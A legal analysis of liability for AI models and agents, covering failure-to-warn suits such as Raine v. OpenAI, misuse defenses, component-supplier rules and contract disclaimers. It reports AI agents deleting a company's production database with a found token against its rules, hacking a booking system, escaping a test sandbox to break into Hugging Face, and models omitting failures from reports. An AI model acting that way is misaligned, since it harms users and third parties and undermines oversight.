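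Engadget's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* reports that Winters accuses OpenAI of negligence and the unauthorized practice of medicine. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis, or treatment". If ChatGPT had opened its answers to Winters with that sentence, OpenAI would have a strong defense. If the sentence appeared only in terms of use or small print, while the answers told him when to see a doctor, he can argue that the answers negated the warning.

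The second case is closer to Accident C because it concerns the dose of a medicine. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

In Accident C, a disclaimer would be more believable than it is on a health tool. A family that obeyed "not for medical questions" would still have everything it paid for, and the vendor did not ask anyone to upload medical records. The vendor could also argue that the parent already had a better warning, since children's fever medicine normally comes with dosing directions. The parents could respond that the agent gave a specific dose for a specific child without hesitation, and that a line in the terms of use did nothing at that moment. They would also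 return to the rule in *Martinez*. The vendor could have instructed the agent to decline questions about doses and refer people to a pharmacist, and with some models that instruction works nearly every time. A disclaimer is a poor substitute for that instruction when a child's health depends on the answer.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known failure-to-warn claims against an AI company concern Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The following account of ChatGPT's role comes from their allegations, which OpenAI disputes.

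According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam came to treat ChatGPT as a confidant, and it gave him encouragement and detailed information about suicide. His parents say OpenAI failed to warn of the risk of psychological dependency, exposure to harmful content, the limits of the safety features, and the special danger to vulnerable minors. They bring this claim in both strict liability and negligence. They say they could have monitored or prevented Adam's use if the warnings had been adequate.

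The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI marketed the model as "a helpful, safe tool for homework and general assistance", and that parents therefore had no reason to suspect what else it might discuss. OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT only for homework, so this is not quite a case of marketing for a narrow use. But a parent who sees a child use it for homework may well think of it as a homework tool, and a warning addressed only to the child would not correct that impression.

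To support their design claims, the parents point out that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics and ended those exchanges. They say it never ended a conversation with Adam, although OpenAI's own monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If a jury accepts this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a safer design was not feasible. The warning claim would then matter less, because on the parents' account OpenAI could have removed much of the danger.

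In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by TechSpot. It pointed to its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to treat the output as their only source of truth. It also said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards by claiming to be inventing a character, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

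The crisis-line referrals are OpenAI's best answer to the warning claims, since they were prominent and arrived at the right moment. But a referral directs a person in distress to help without warning him, or his parents, that the product may go on discussing suicide afterward. The Raines argue that the referrals even made things worse by creating a false impression of safety. The terms of service are weaker evidence for OpenAI, because a rule against a use shows that the company had thought of it, which makes the use harder to call unforeseeable.

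Causation may be the hardest issue for the family. California courts would want evidence that a warning would have changed what Adam or his parents did, and OpenAI will argue that his illness would have led to his death anyway. The parents' claim about their own behavior is more persuasive, because a parent who knew of the danger could have acted on it even if a teenager in crisis would not.

The case is still undecided. It is one of the cases that the San Francisco court coordinated early in 2026, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports. In August, Judge Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families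 as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### New model, same name

A warning about an AI product can become outdated overnight if the product changes, even when its name and icon stay the same. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarizes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, another of the California cases, in which the parents of a 23-year-old man allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model.

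Under Section 10 of the Restatement (Third), a seller must warn people after a sale if it knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk that is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. The duty applies only if the seller can identify the people affected, they probably don't know of the risk, and the seller can reach them with a warning they can act on. Not every state accepts this duty, and makers of ordinary goods often can't meet the practical conditions. A toaster company, for example, rarely knows who owns its toasters. The household agent's vendor, by contrast, has an email address for every customer and can display a warning on the screen the same day.

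An update may also count as supplying a new product. The vendor would then have to warn of every risk knowable on the day of the update, including those it had learned of since the family signed up. Courts have not settled this for AI models, but treating the update as a new product seems the better view when the vendor replaces the whole underlying model. The family's experience with the old version can add to the danger, because a family whose agent has only moved files for a year is unlikely to check whether it has started deleting them.

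Companies also learn about old models while testing new ones. The Raines cite the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's August 2025 report on its safety tests of that model. They say it suggests that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which it scored 100 percent in a category covering instructions for self-harm. In longer conversations, which are closer to how people use the product, it scored 73.5 percent. These results appeared four months after Adam's death, so a warning based on them could not have helped him. They may still help his parents show that OpenAI could have known of the danger earlier, because nothing they describe about the longer test depends on technology that OpenAI lacked in 2024. A post-sale warning to people still using GPT-4o that August should contain this sort of information.

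### Does a system card warn anyone?

System cards are often the most candid account of what can go wrong with a model. The household agent's vendor may have read the card for the model it licenses, but the family almost certainly hasn't and may not even know which model the agent uses.

In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a company had supplied asbestos to a manufacturer that knew a great deal about the material. The Supreme Court of California held that a supplier can meet its duty to the eventual users by warning a knowledgeable buyer, or by selling to one that already knows the danger, but only if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on that buyer to pass the warning on. A model developer that supplies a vendor is in a similar position. Publishing a system card might be enough to warn the vendor, but the developer would also need some reason to believe that the vendor warns its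 customers, such as a contract that requires it. A developer that licenses its model to thousands of small companies through an automatic sign-up page would find it hard to show that it had such a reason.

A card for the model also leaves out whatever the vendor added, such as the household agent's access to a payment account or the setting that lets it pay without asking. The vendor would have to document those additions itself, and few companies do. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, found agent-specific system cards for only four. For 25, it found no published results from the company's own safety testing.

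A safeguard that a developer adds to its own product may not protect families who use another vendor's agent built on the same model. When OpenAI announced its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It added that extra instructions in Codex, its own coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A vendor that builds a household agent on one of these models would presumably have to write and test similar instructions itself. If it doesn't, the agent might fail to open an insurance bill, report that it has dealt with the month's paperwork, and leave the family to discover after a fire that their policy has lapsed.

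The family could not have guarded against that without knowing that the agent sometimes leaves out its failures. The vendor could have known, because the developer had published it. A system card may help an injured customer more as evidence than it did as a warning, because it establishes that from its publication date the vendor could no longer call the risk unknowable.

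## Who answers when the agent or its user goes beyond the marketed use?

A company may also argue in its defense that the harm came from a use it never sold, as OpenAI does in *Raine* when it pleads "unintended use". With an AI agent, either the user or the agent can go beyond the marketed use. In Accident C, the parent does so by asking a paperwork agent about medicine. In Accident B, the parent asks the household agent to tidy folders, which is what it is marketed for, and the agent destroys records nobody asked it to delete. The law of misuse developed around users like the parent in Accident C, and it is little help to a vendor whose agent goes beyond the marketed use on its own.

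### When the user asks for something else

Many courts, including the *Barker* court, consider which uses a manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen, not only the use it intended. A furniture maker, for example, can foresee that people will stand on chairs to reach high shelves. Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant that pleads misuse must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should be considered the sole cause of the harm.

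Marketing can make a misuse easier to foresee. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a driver who had been drinking took a Mercury Cougar past 100 miles an hour, and the tread came off a tire not designed for that speed. A federal appeals court upheld Ford's liability, noting that Ford had marketed the car to appeal to young drivers. But in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), another appeals court held that fertilizer makers were not liable for the 1993 terrorist bombing of the World Trade Center.

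A parent's question about a fever is much closer to speeding in a fast car than to building a bomb, and the vendor's records may contain hundreds of similar questions.

Even a foreseeable misuse can reduce what a claimant recovers. Under comparative fault, a jury gives each responsible person a percentage of the blame and reduces the claimant's award by the claimant's own share. The Supreme Court of California extended this rule to strict liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). The driver in that case was thrown from his car when the door came open in a crash. He had been drinking and was not wearing his shoulder harness. Some states award nothing to a claimant who bears half or more of the blame. In Accident C the injured person is the child, and courts generally do not reduce a child's own claim because a parent was careless. The jury can still assign the parent a share of the blame.

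In Accident A, the vendor would argue that the thief's crime was a superseding cause, a later event so unexpected that the law treats it, rather than the defendant's conduct, as the cause of the harm. A stranger's crime can qualify, but usually not if the defendant's conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime. A company that makes a flimsy lock cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. The vendor of an agent that pays bills from a family's inbox is in much the same position when someone sends a forged bill.

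### The comparison with off-label medicine

American law has long dealt with medical products used for purposes not on the label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses. Doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use, but the manufacturer generally may not promote those uses. The FDA therefore has to determine which uses the manufacturer intends, and it does not rely solely on what the company says.

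FDA regulations look for "objective intent". The evidence can include labels, advertisements, what sales staff say, the design of the product and the circumstances in which the company sells it. *United States v. Travia* (2001) concerned people who sold balloons of laughing gas at a rock concert without any label or advertisement. The judge accepted that the setting could show what the sellers intended. The agency added a limit in 2021: a company's knowledge that doctors prescribe its approved product off-label is not enough, by itself, to prove that the company intends that use. (The EU AI Act's term "intended purpose" also takes account of sales material.)

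By analogy, the household agent's vendor would not be selling a medical product merely because it knew that some parents asked about fevers. Its position would be much weaker if it ran an advertisement in which a father asks the agent about a rash. However, records that do not prove intent can be excellent proof of foreseeability, so a log full of medical questions might badly hurt the vendor in front of a jury even if it caused no trouble with the FDA.

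The comparison is too favorable to the vendor in other ways. A doctor who prescribes off-label knows the patient and can weigh the research, whereas the parent in Accident C has only the agent's answer. The vendor can also instruct its agent to decline questions about doses, while a drug company cannot stop a doctor from writing a prescription. The vendor therefore has a weaker claim to the legal tolerance that drug companies receive.

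### When the agent leaves its task

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The request was ordinary, but the agent allegedly chose a wrongful way to fulfill it, hacking the booking system and removing another customer from the class.

A misuse defense requires that the user did something unexpected with the product. This user asked an assistant to book a class, and the customer who lost the place had not used the agent at all. The company could argue that the misuse happened earlier, for example when the user gave the agent access to so many accounts. That argument is difficult to make when the product cannot work without the access, as with the household agent, which has to read the family's email to find the bills.

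### PocketOS

An incident in April 2026 shows how these arguments arise in practice. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, described the incident in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On April 24, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test version of the PocketOS system when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. Without asking, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live customer database and the backups stored with it.

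The agent had used an access token (a digital key) that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the staff had no record of them. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

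PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and many people read the list as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The list is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted. A record of which commands ran, and with whose permission, would be more useful in court.

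Crane directed most of his criticism at Cursor and Railway. Cursor's documentation described "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging a live system, and Railway's API let one request delete everything without confirmation. He argued that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems that issue the keys and carry out the deletions should enforce the limits.

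Railway gave its side in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any other. Crane had complained that every token gave full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the setup process did not make clear which to choose. Railway recovered all the data. It already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours in case customers changed their minds, and it extended that delay to requests from other software. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers choose tokens.

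Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, read this as an admission of some culpability. But Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permissions token in comments to ABC News. ABC also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) includes no reply from either. Crane told ABC that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI but had thought his company was protected.

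Cursor's replies to other customers suggest how it might defend itself. In *Your AI assistant completely deleted all my files from my computer*, a thread on its support forum, a representative called the agent "a tool that runs commands on the user's request" and refused compensation because the command came from the user's own session. The representative advised the user to blocklist dangerous commands, then admitted that this feature was experimental and not widely available. In *Bug Report*, a thread about a different loss, Cursor replied that such a destructive action "should always require confirmation". In a third thread, *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, Cursor said its engineers knew of this type of problem and were working on better safeguards.

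If PocketOS sued Cursor, a misuse defense would probably fail. PocketOS was using a coding agent to code, and complaints about destructive commands would help it show that Cursor could foresee them. Cursor could more plausibly argue comparative fault, because PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup stored elsewhere. PocketOS would answer that nobody had told it how powerful the token was.

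In a suit against Railway, the court would have to decide whether the jury may hear about the repair. Federal courts do not admit evidence of a later fix to prove that the old design was defective, though they may admit it to show that a safer design was feasible if the defendant denies that. California courts, by contrast, have admitted evidence of later fixes in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

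Accident B is a smaller version of the same event. The vendor could blame the family for keeping only one copy of its records, and a jury might reduce the award for that. But the vendor would have trouble arguing misuse, because the parent was using the filing agent to file.

### Can a company blame the AI?

Another defense, suggested by the phrase "rogue AI", is that the software caused the harm and the company did not. Air Canada came close to arguing this about its chatbot in *Moffatt*. California has prohibited the defense since January 1, 2026. Under AB 316, codified at Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not assert that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

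The sponsor of AB 316 called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in a statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts more exactly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The bill does not make anyone liable. The claimant must still prove a defect or carelessness, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defenses and evidence, according to a California Legislature analysis.

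The word "used" gives AB 316 a wide reach. If a rental company sued PocketOS over lost bookings, PocketOS, like Cursor, could not defend itself by blaming the agent. Railway might fall outside the statute, since it did not develop or modify the coding agent and arguably did not use it. Either way, Railway could make Cooper's point that the customer's AI had too much access, because AB 316 lets any defendant argue that someone else was at fault.

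A defendant barred from arguing that the AI acted on its own may argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. This defense could bring back much of the barred argument, but it is harder to win because it depends on what the company knew or should have known, and published tests such as those by Cao and colleagues and Qu and colleagues have made many kinds of overreach foreseeable.

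FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has taken a similar position. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that where companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions. He does not want new laws yet. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in effect need detailed logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits were enforced.

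Ferguson's comparison fits an agent that follows a bad instruction better than one that disobeys a good one. Nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete the database, and doing so broke its written rules. Brinsa responds that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded its access, which people had given it. Investigators can therefore look at who gave an agent its access, even when no one ordered the harmful act. Still, as Brinsa says, Ferguson was describing how he intends to enforce existing law, and no court or statute has adopted his view.

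### Inferring carelessness from what the agent did

A claimant who gets past these defenses still has to prove what the company did wrong, and most of the evidence is on the company's servers. Ramakrishnan proposes easing this problem by borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability. That doctrine lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, if such failures do not ordinarily happen without a defect and the claimant rules out other causes. In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), a woman died in a house fire that her family traced to a refrigerator's wiring. The fire had consumed the wiring, and the defendants blamed grease on the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to a jury because the family had expert evidence that the fire did not start at the stove.

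Ramakrishnan would apply this inference in negligence law when an AI's behavior is closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong such as destroying someone's property), or when it clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. In either case, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless, but the jury could still believe the developer's account of its precautions and find for the developer. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, reasons similarly that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the underlying data.

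The PocketOS deletion is a good candidate. A contractor who found a key in someone else's drawer and used it to empty a storeroom would have committed a wrong, even if they were trying to solve a problem. Accident B probably qualifies too, since people legitimately expect a filing assistant not to destroy the only copy of a record. Accident A is a weaker candidate because good forgeries fool human bookkeepers as well. The narrow label matters again in Accident C, where the vendor would argue that nobody can legitimately expect safe medical advice from paperwork software. The parents would reply that anyone can legitimately expect it not to recommend an overdose.

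One objection to inferring carelessness from an agent's misbehavior is that a language model might misbehave even if its developer took every reasonable precaution, whereas a refrigerator rarely catches fire unless something is wrong with it. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises this possibility about agents generally in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. He writes that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, companies have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework at all. On that assumption, a jury can infer little about the developer's care from the misbehavior alone. The best answer is that the developer has the test results and logs, so it can prove its care more easily than a third party can disprove it. But if juries come to treat every serious failure as proof of carelessness, the doctrine will in effect impose strict liability.

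People who favor strict liability object that a victim gets nothing if the developer proves it was careful. They may have to persuade legislatures to change the law. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful.

A more practical difficulty is deciding whose carelessness the jury should infer. The family in *Speller* had to rule out the stove as the cause of the fire. PocketOS would have to consider Anthropic's model, Cursor's software, Railway's interface and its own stray token, any of which might have been the cause. The proposal works best when one company trained the model, built the agent and set its permissions.

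### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI controlled all of those things in July 2026, when agents it was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), the state alleges that 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions over two and a half days. The state seeks civil penalties and stronger safeguards.

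Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. Iowa's complaint and the four advocacy groups' unfair competition suit also concern OpenAI's test agents. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, Axios reports. A senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of the dangers AI poses to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

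The claims in these suits have to rest on OpenAI's conduct rather than on strict product liability, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and Hugging Face was neither their buyer nor their user. There was no label to compare with what the agents did and no customer whose misuse OpenAI could blame. A state that asks for civil penalties is enforcing its own statutes and does not need an injured customer.

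Hacking laws were written for people. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that they are poorly suited to extending liability to agents, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only if someone intentionally accesses a computer, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

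A negligence claim does not require intent, and here it may not need the malfunction doctrine. Zweifel-Keegan describes the intruders as "improperly sandboxed hacker bots". If OpenAI was testing their ability to attack computers, the failure to contain them would be the most obvious basis for alleging carelessness. But Hugging Face's main loss was presumably the cost of investigating and cleaning up, and negligence law often denies recovery for purely financial harm. Ramakrishnan also wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong, and breaking into another company's computers is a clear example.

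## How is the loss divided between model developer, vendor and customer?

Two companies usually supply the household agent, and the family has a contract with only one of them. Tort law determines whether an injured person can sue the vendor, the model developer or both. Contracts, most of which the companies write, then determine much of what each party finally pays.

### The rule for component makers

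A part can be sound and still end up in a dangerous machine. Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) therefore makes a component's seller liable only in limited situations. One is that the component itself is defective and causes the harm. The other is that the seller "substantially participates" in integrating a sound component into another company's design, the integration makes the finished product defective, and that defect causes the harm. California applies the same participation test, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, and Tennessee adopted section 5 in the Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). (In Europe, the new directive makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer.)

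Under the same rule, the seller of a non-defective component generally has no duty to warn about the finished product if the seller took no part in integrating the component into it, according to an article from The Florida Bar.

Companies that sell off-the-shelf parts often avoid liability, as the law firm Hodgson Russ notes, but the risk grows once they help fit those parts into a customer's product. Under the drafters' comment e to section 5, a seller participates substantially if, for example, it designs a part to work specifically in the buyer's product, helps modify that product to accept the part, or plays a large role in choosing the part. Neither building a part to the buyer's specifications nor giving technical advice is enough by itself.

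### Teflon in jaw implants

The litigation over DuPont's Teflon shows how much protection a supplier can get. Charles Homsy, the founder of Vitek, invented a jaw implant made partly from Teflon. A layer of Teflon film faced the lower jaw and was supposed to resist wear, but it broke into particles, and patients alleged that the implants wore away the surrounding bone. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont in about 280 cases. DuPont's materials made up a few cents' worth of an implant that sold for at least $50.

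DuPont had known of the danger for decades. In March 1967 it wrote to the hospital where Homsy worked that it did not make Teflon for medical use and had not done the necessary long-term studies. It also cited published reports that Teflon implants tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. It required the hospital to sign a disclaimer and rely on its own medical judgment. Homsy answered that DuPont's account of the research was "crucially incomplete" and that later work had solved the problems. DuPont sent Vitek a similar statement in 1977, and the FDA authorized the jaw implants in 1983. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek in 1989, and the FDA ordered the implants off the market in 1991.

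In *In re TMJ Implants*, Judge Bowman (1996) upheld summary judgment for DuPont, which had supplied the film Vitek used in its jaw implants. He reasoned that the film was safe in many industrial uses and that Vitek alone had decided to use it in implants. If DuPont had designed the film differently, "it simply would not have been FEP film". The patients argued that DuPont could foresee the use, but Bowman considered that irrelevant, because a supplier responsible for every foreseeable use would need an expert in each customer's line of business.

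Bowman's reasoning gives suppliers a large advantage. The vendor of the household agent may be liable for foreseeable uses it never advertised, such as a question about a child's fever, while the company that supplied the model might not be, even if it foresaw the same question. But Bowman also noted that a supplier may be liable if it specially designed the part for a particular use or exercised some control over the finished product's design.

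Judge Heaney, dissenting in *Temporomandibular Joint Implant Recipients v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours*, agreed that component makers should not have to research every application. He argued that DuPont needed no research because it already knew how Vitek would use the Teflon film and that the use was dangerous. He would have let a jury decide what DuPont knew and whether it should have warned Vitek adequately or refused to sell Teflon for implants.

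Heaney's view did not prevail. Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* notes that the suppliers won the DuPont cases even though the implant maker was insolvent. Congress later protected suppliers of implant materials by statute, although the text on GovInfo still allows liability when a supplier fails to meet contractual requirements or specifications.

The US Supreme Court came closer to Heaney's position in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) (discussed in Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn*). Manufacturers had sold the Navy pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work as intended. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires an added part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realize this. The decision covers only maritime cases.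 Law professor Fischer (2002) wrote that the component cases often appear "confused and contradictory", so a model developer should not count on every court following Bowman.

### Is a general-purpose model like Teflon?

A developer that offers the same model to every business, and takes no part in what the vendor builds with it, looks much like DuPont. The model can still be a component even though it does most of the agent's work. The Fifth Circuit recounts that, in a case about deaths involving a generator, a trial judge treated Fuji as the maker of the engine alone and held that it owed no duty to the people who died.

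DuPont's Teflon film was harmless in many products but dangerous in a jaw implant, whereas a model that recommends the wrong dose for a child could make the same mistake in any product that allows the question. The parents in Accident C can therefore argue that the component itself is defective, which would make the developer liable even if it took no part in the integration. The developer would reply that every general-purpose model makes mistakes, and that a model unable to discuss medicine would no longer be general-purpose. That reply is weaker than DuPont's, because a developer can train a model to refer questions about doses to a pharmacist without removing its other abilities.

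DuPont also lost control of its film once the film shipped, whereas many developers run their models on their own servers and can often see how vendors use them. Running a component differs from helping to design the finished product, so running the model may not satisfy section 5. But the developer's records could show what it knew, which would matter to a court that found Heaney persuasive.

How much closer fine-tuning brings a developer to liability depends on who does it. If the vendor uploads old invoices to an automatic service and chooses the settings, the developer has supplied little more than a tool. If the developer's engineers select the examples and adjust the model until it handles household bills as the vendor wants, they are designing a part for one product. Even then, the developer is liable only if integrating the model into the product caused the defect. A developer that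 only taught the model to read invoices could argue that the vendor alone decided to let the agent pay without asking.

Joint marketing is weaker evidence, since section 5 concerns design, not promotion. It could still make the developer liable for its own false statements about the agent. It may also lead the family's lawyers to emails showing that the two companies' engineers worked together before the launch.

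Approving a use may not amount to control over the product's design. DuPont learned what Homsy planned, obtained a signed disclaimer and filled the orders, and the court in Bowman held that DuPont had exercised no control over the design. A developer that confirms that its policies permit household bookkeeping has done no more than DuPont. But if the developer reviews the vendor's design and insists on a confirmation step before payments, it has some control over the finished product. The rule would then have the awkward result of increasing the developer's legal risk when it makes the agent safer.

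### Google's role in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia sued both Character Technologies and Google, where Character's founders had worked. She alleged that the model behind Character.AI originated at Google, and that Google had contributed technology and substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Google said it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the app or any component of it.

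In May 2025, Judge Conway allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to continue. The case settled before anyone proved how much Google had done. The ruling helps claimants because it shows that a judge can apply the component rule to a language model. But Google's alleged ties to the app were unusually close, whereas most vendors only buy access to a model.

### Selling another company's model as one's own

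The vendor can less easily argue that the defect came from someone else. Under section 14 of the Restatement (Third), a business that sells another company's product as its own is liable as though it had manufactured it. This rule matters because some states exempt mere sellers and distributors from strict liability, as Bowman mentioned in the Teflon case.

The household agent's vendor would have trouble using such an exemption anyway, because it designed much of the product itself by writing the instructions, connecting the payment account and choosing the default settings. Section 14 matters more to a company that buys a complete agent from someone else and adds only its logo and an advertisement, but is still the manufacturer as far as the injured customer is concerned.

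The developer's name may also appear on the agent, for example in a "powered by" badge. Under a comment to section 14, a company that licenses its trademark is liable when it participates substantially in the product's design, manufacture or distribution, so the badge alone would probably not make the developer liable.

### When a customer hands over a decision

Third parties can also bring claims against a business that uses an AI agent, and *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the software vendor shares that liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and never got one. Federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers and to their agents, meaning those who act on their behalf.

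In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent of the employers that used its software, because they had allegedly delegated their traditional task of rejecting candidates to the software. The plaintiff, Mobley, said he received one rejection in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025, Lin allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

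The reasoning depends on the wording of those statutes, so it does not help the family in Accident A. It could matter if a small firm bought an agent for office paperwork and then used it to rank job applicants. Workday sold its software for hiring, but this vendor could argue that it never agreed to rank applicants for anyone. The firm would still be responsible for its own hiring.

### Losses of money alone

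AI agents used for office work seldom injure anyone when they fail. They pay the wrong account, miss a tax deadline, order too much stock or send a customer the wrong price. These errors cause pure economic loss, which is usually governed by contract law rather than tort law.

In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that companies operating four oil tankers could not recover in tort for repairs and lost income when the ships' defective turbines damaged only themselves. It reasoned that a buyer can bargain over how well a product will work, and that a manufacturer's liability for every financial consequence of a failure could have no clear limit. California's highest court applied a similar rule between strangers in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), where businesses near a huge gas leak lost customers but suffered no injury or property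 damage.

The argument about bargaining is stronger for a company that negotiates a large software contract than for a family that clicks "I agree". Courts make exceptions for fraud, and sometimes for negligent misrepresentation or a special relationship between the parties. Without an exception, the family in Accident A is unlikely to win a tort claim against the vendor, and even less likely to win one against a developer it has never dealt with.

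The family's claim in Accident B depends on whether deleted records count as damaged property. The answer would be much easier if the agent had destroyed the family's laptop. Insurance cases offer conflicting analogies. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal judge in Arizona held that a power failure that wiped programming from a company's computers had caused physical damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles what a family can recover from an AI vendor.

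### Disclaimers and caps

When a customer must sue in contract rather than tort, the vendor's terms may leave little to recover. If sales law applies, section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a seller disclaim implied warranties. A written disclaimer of the implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes must be conspicuous and use the word "merchantability", though selling the goods "as is" usually works too. A general disclaimer cannot cancel a seller's express promise, so if the vendor advertises that the agent "asks before every payment", that promise can survive small print that disclaims all warranties.

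Section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets the seller limit what the buyer recovers for a broken promise. The seller can exclude consequential damages (losses that follow from the failure) unless the exclusion is unconscionable (grossly unfair). A family might therefore win on the broken promise and recover only part of its subscription fee. If the seller offers only one remedy and that remedy fails in its essential purpose, the buyer can use the Code's other remedies, but courts disagree about whether a separate exclusion of consequential damages also becomes unenforceable.

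The law restricts disclaimers and liability caps much more strictly for bodily injury. For consumer goods, UCC section 2-719 presumes that excluding damages for injury to a person is unconscionable. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), disclaimers and similar terms do not defeat a valid product liability claim for harm to persons from a new product. An injured small child would not have agreed to such terms anyway. California also voids contract terms that exempt a company from responsibility for its own fraud, so a vendor that lied about its agent could not rely on a liability cap.

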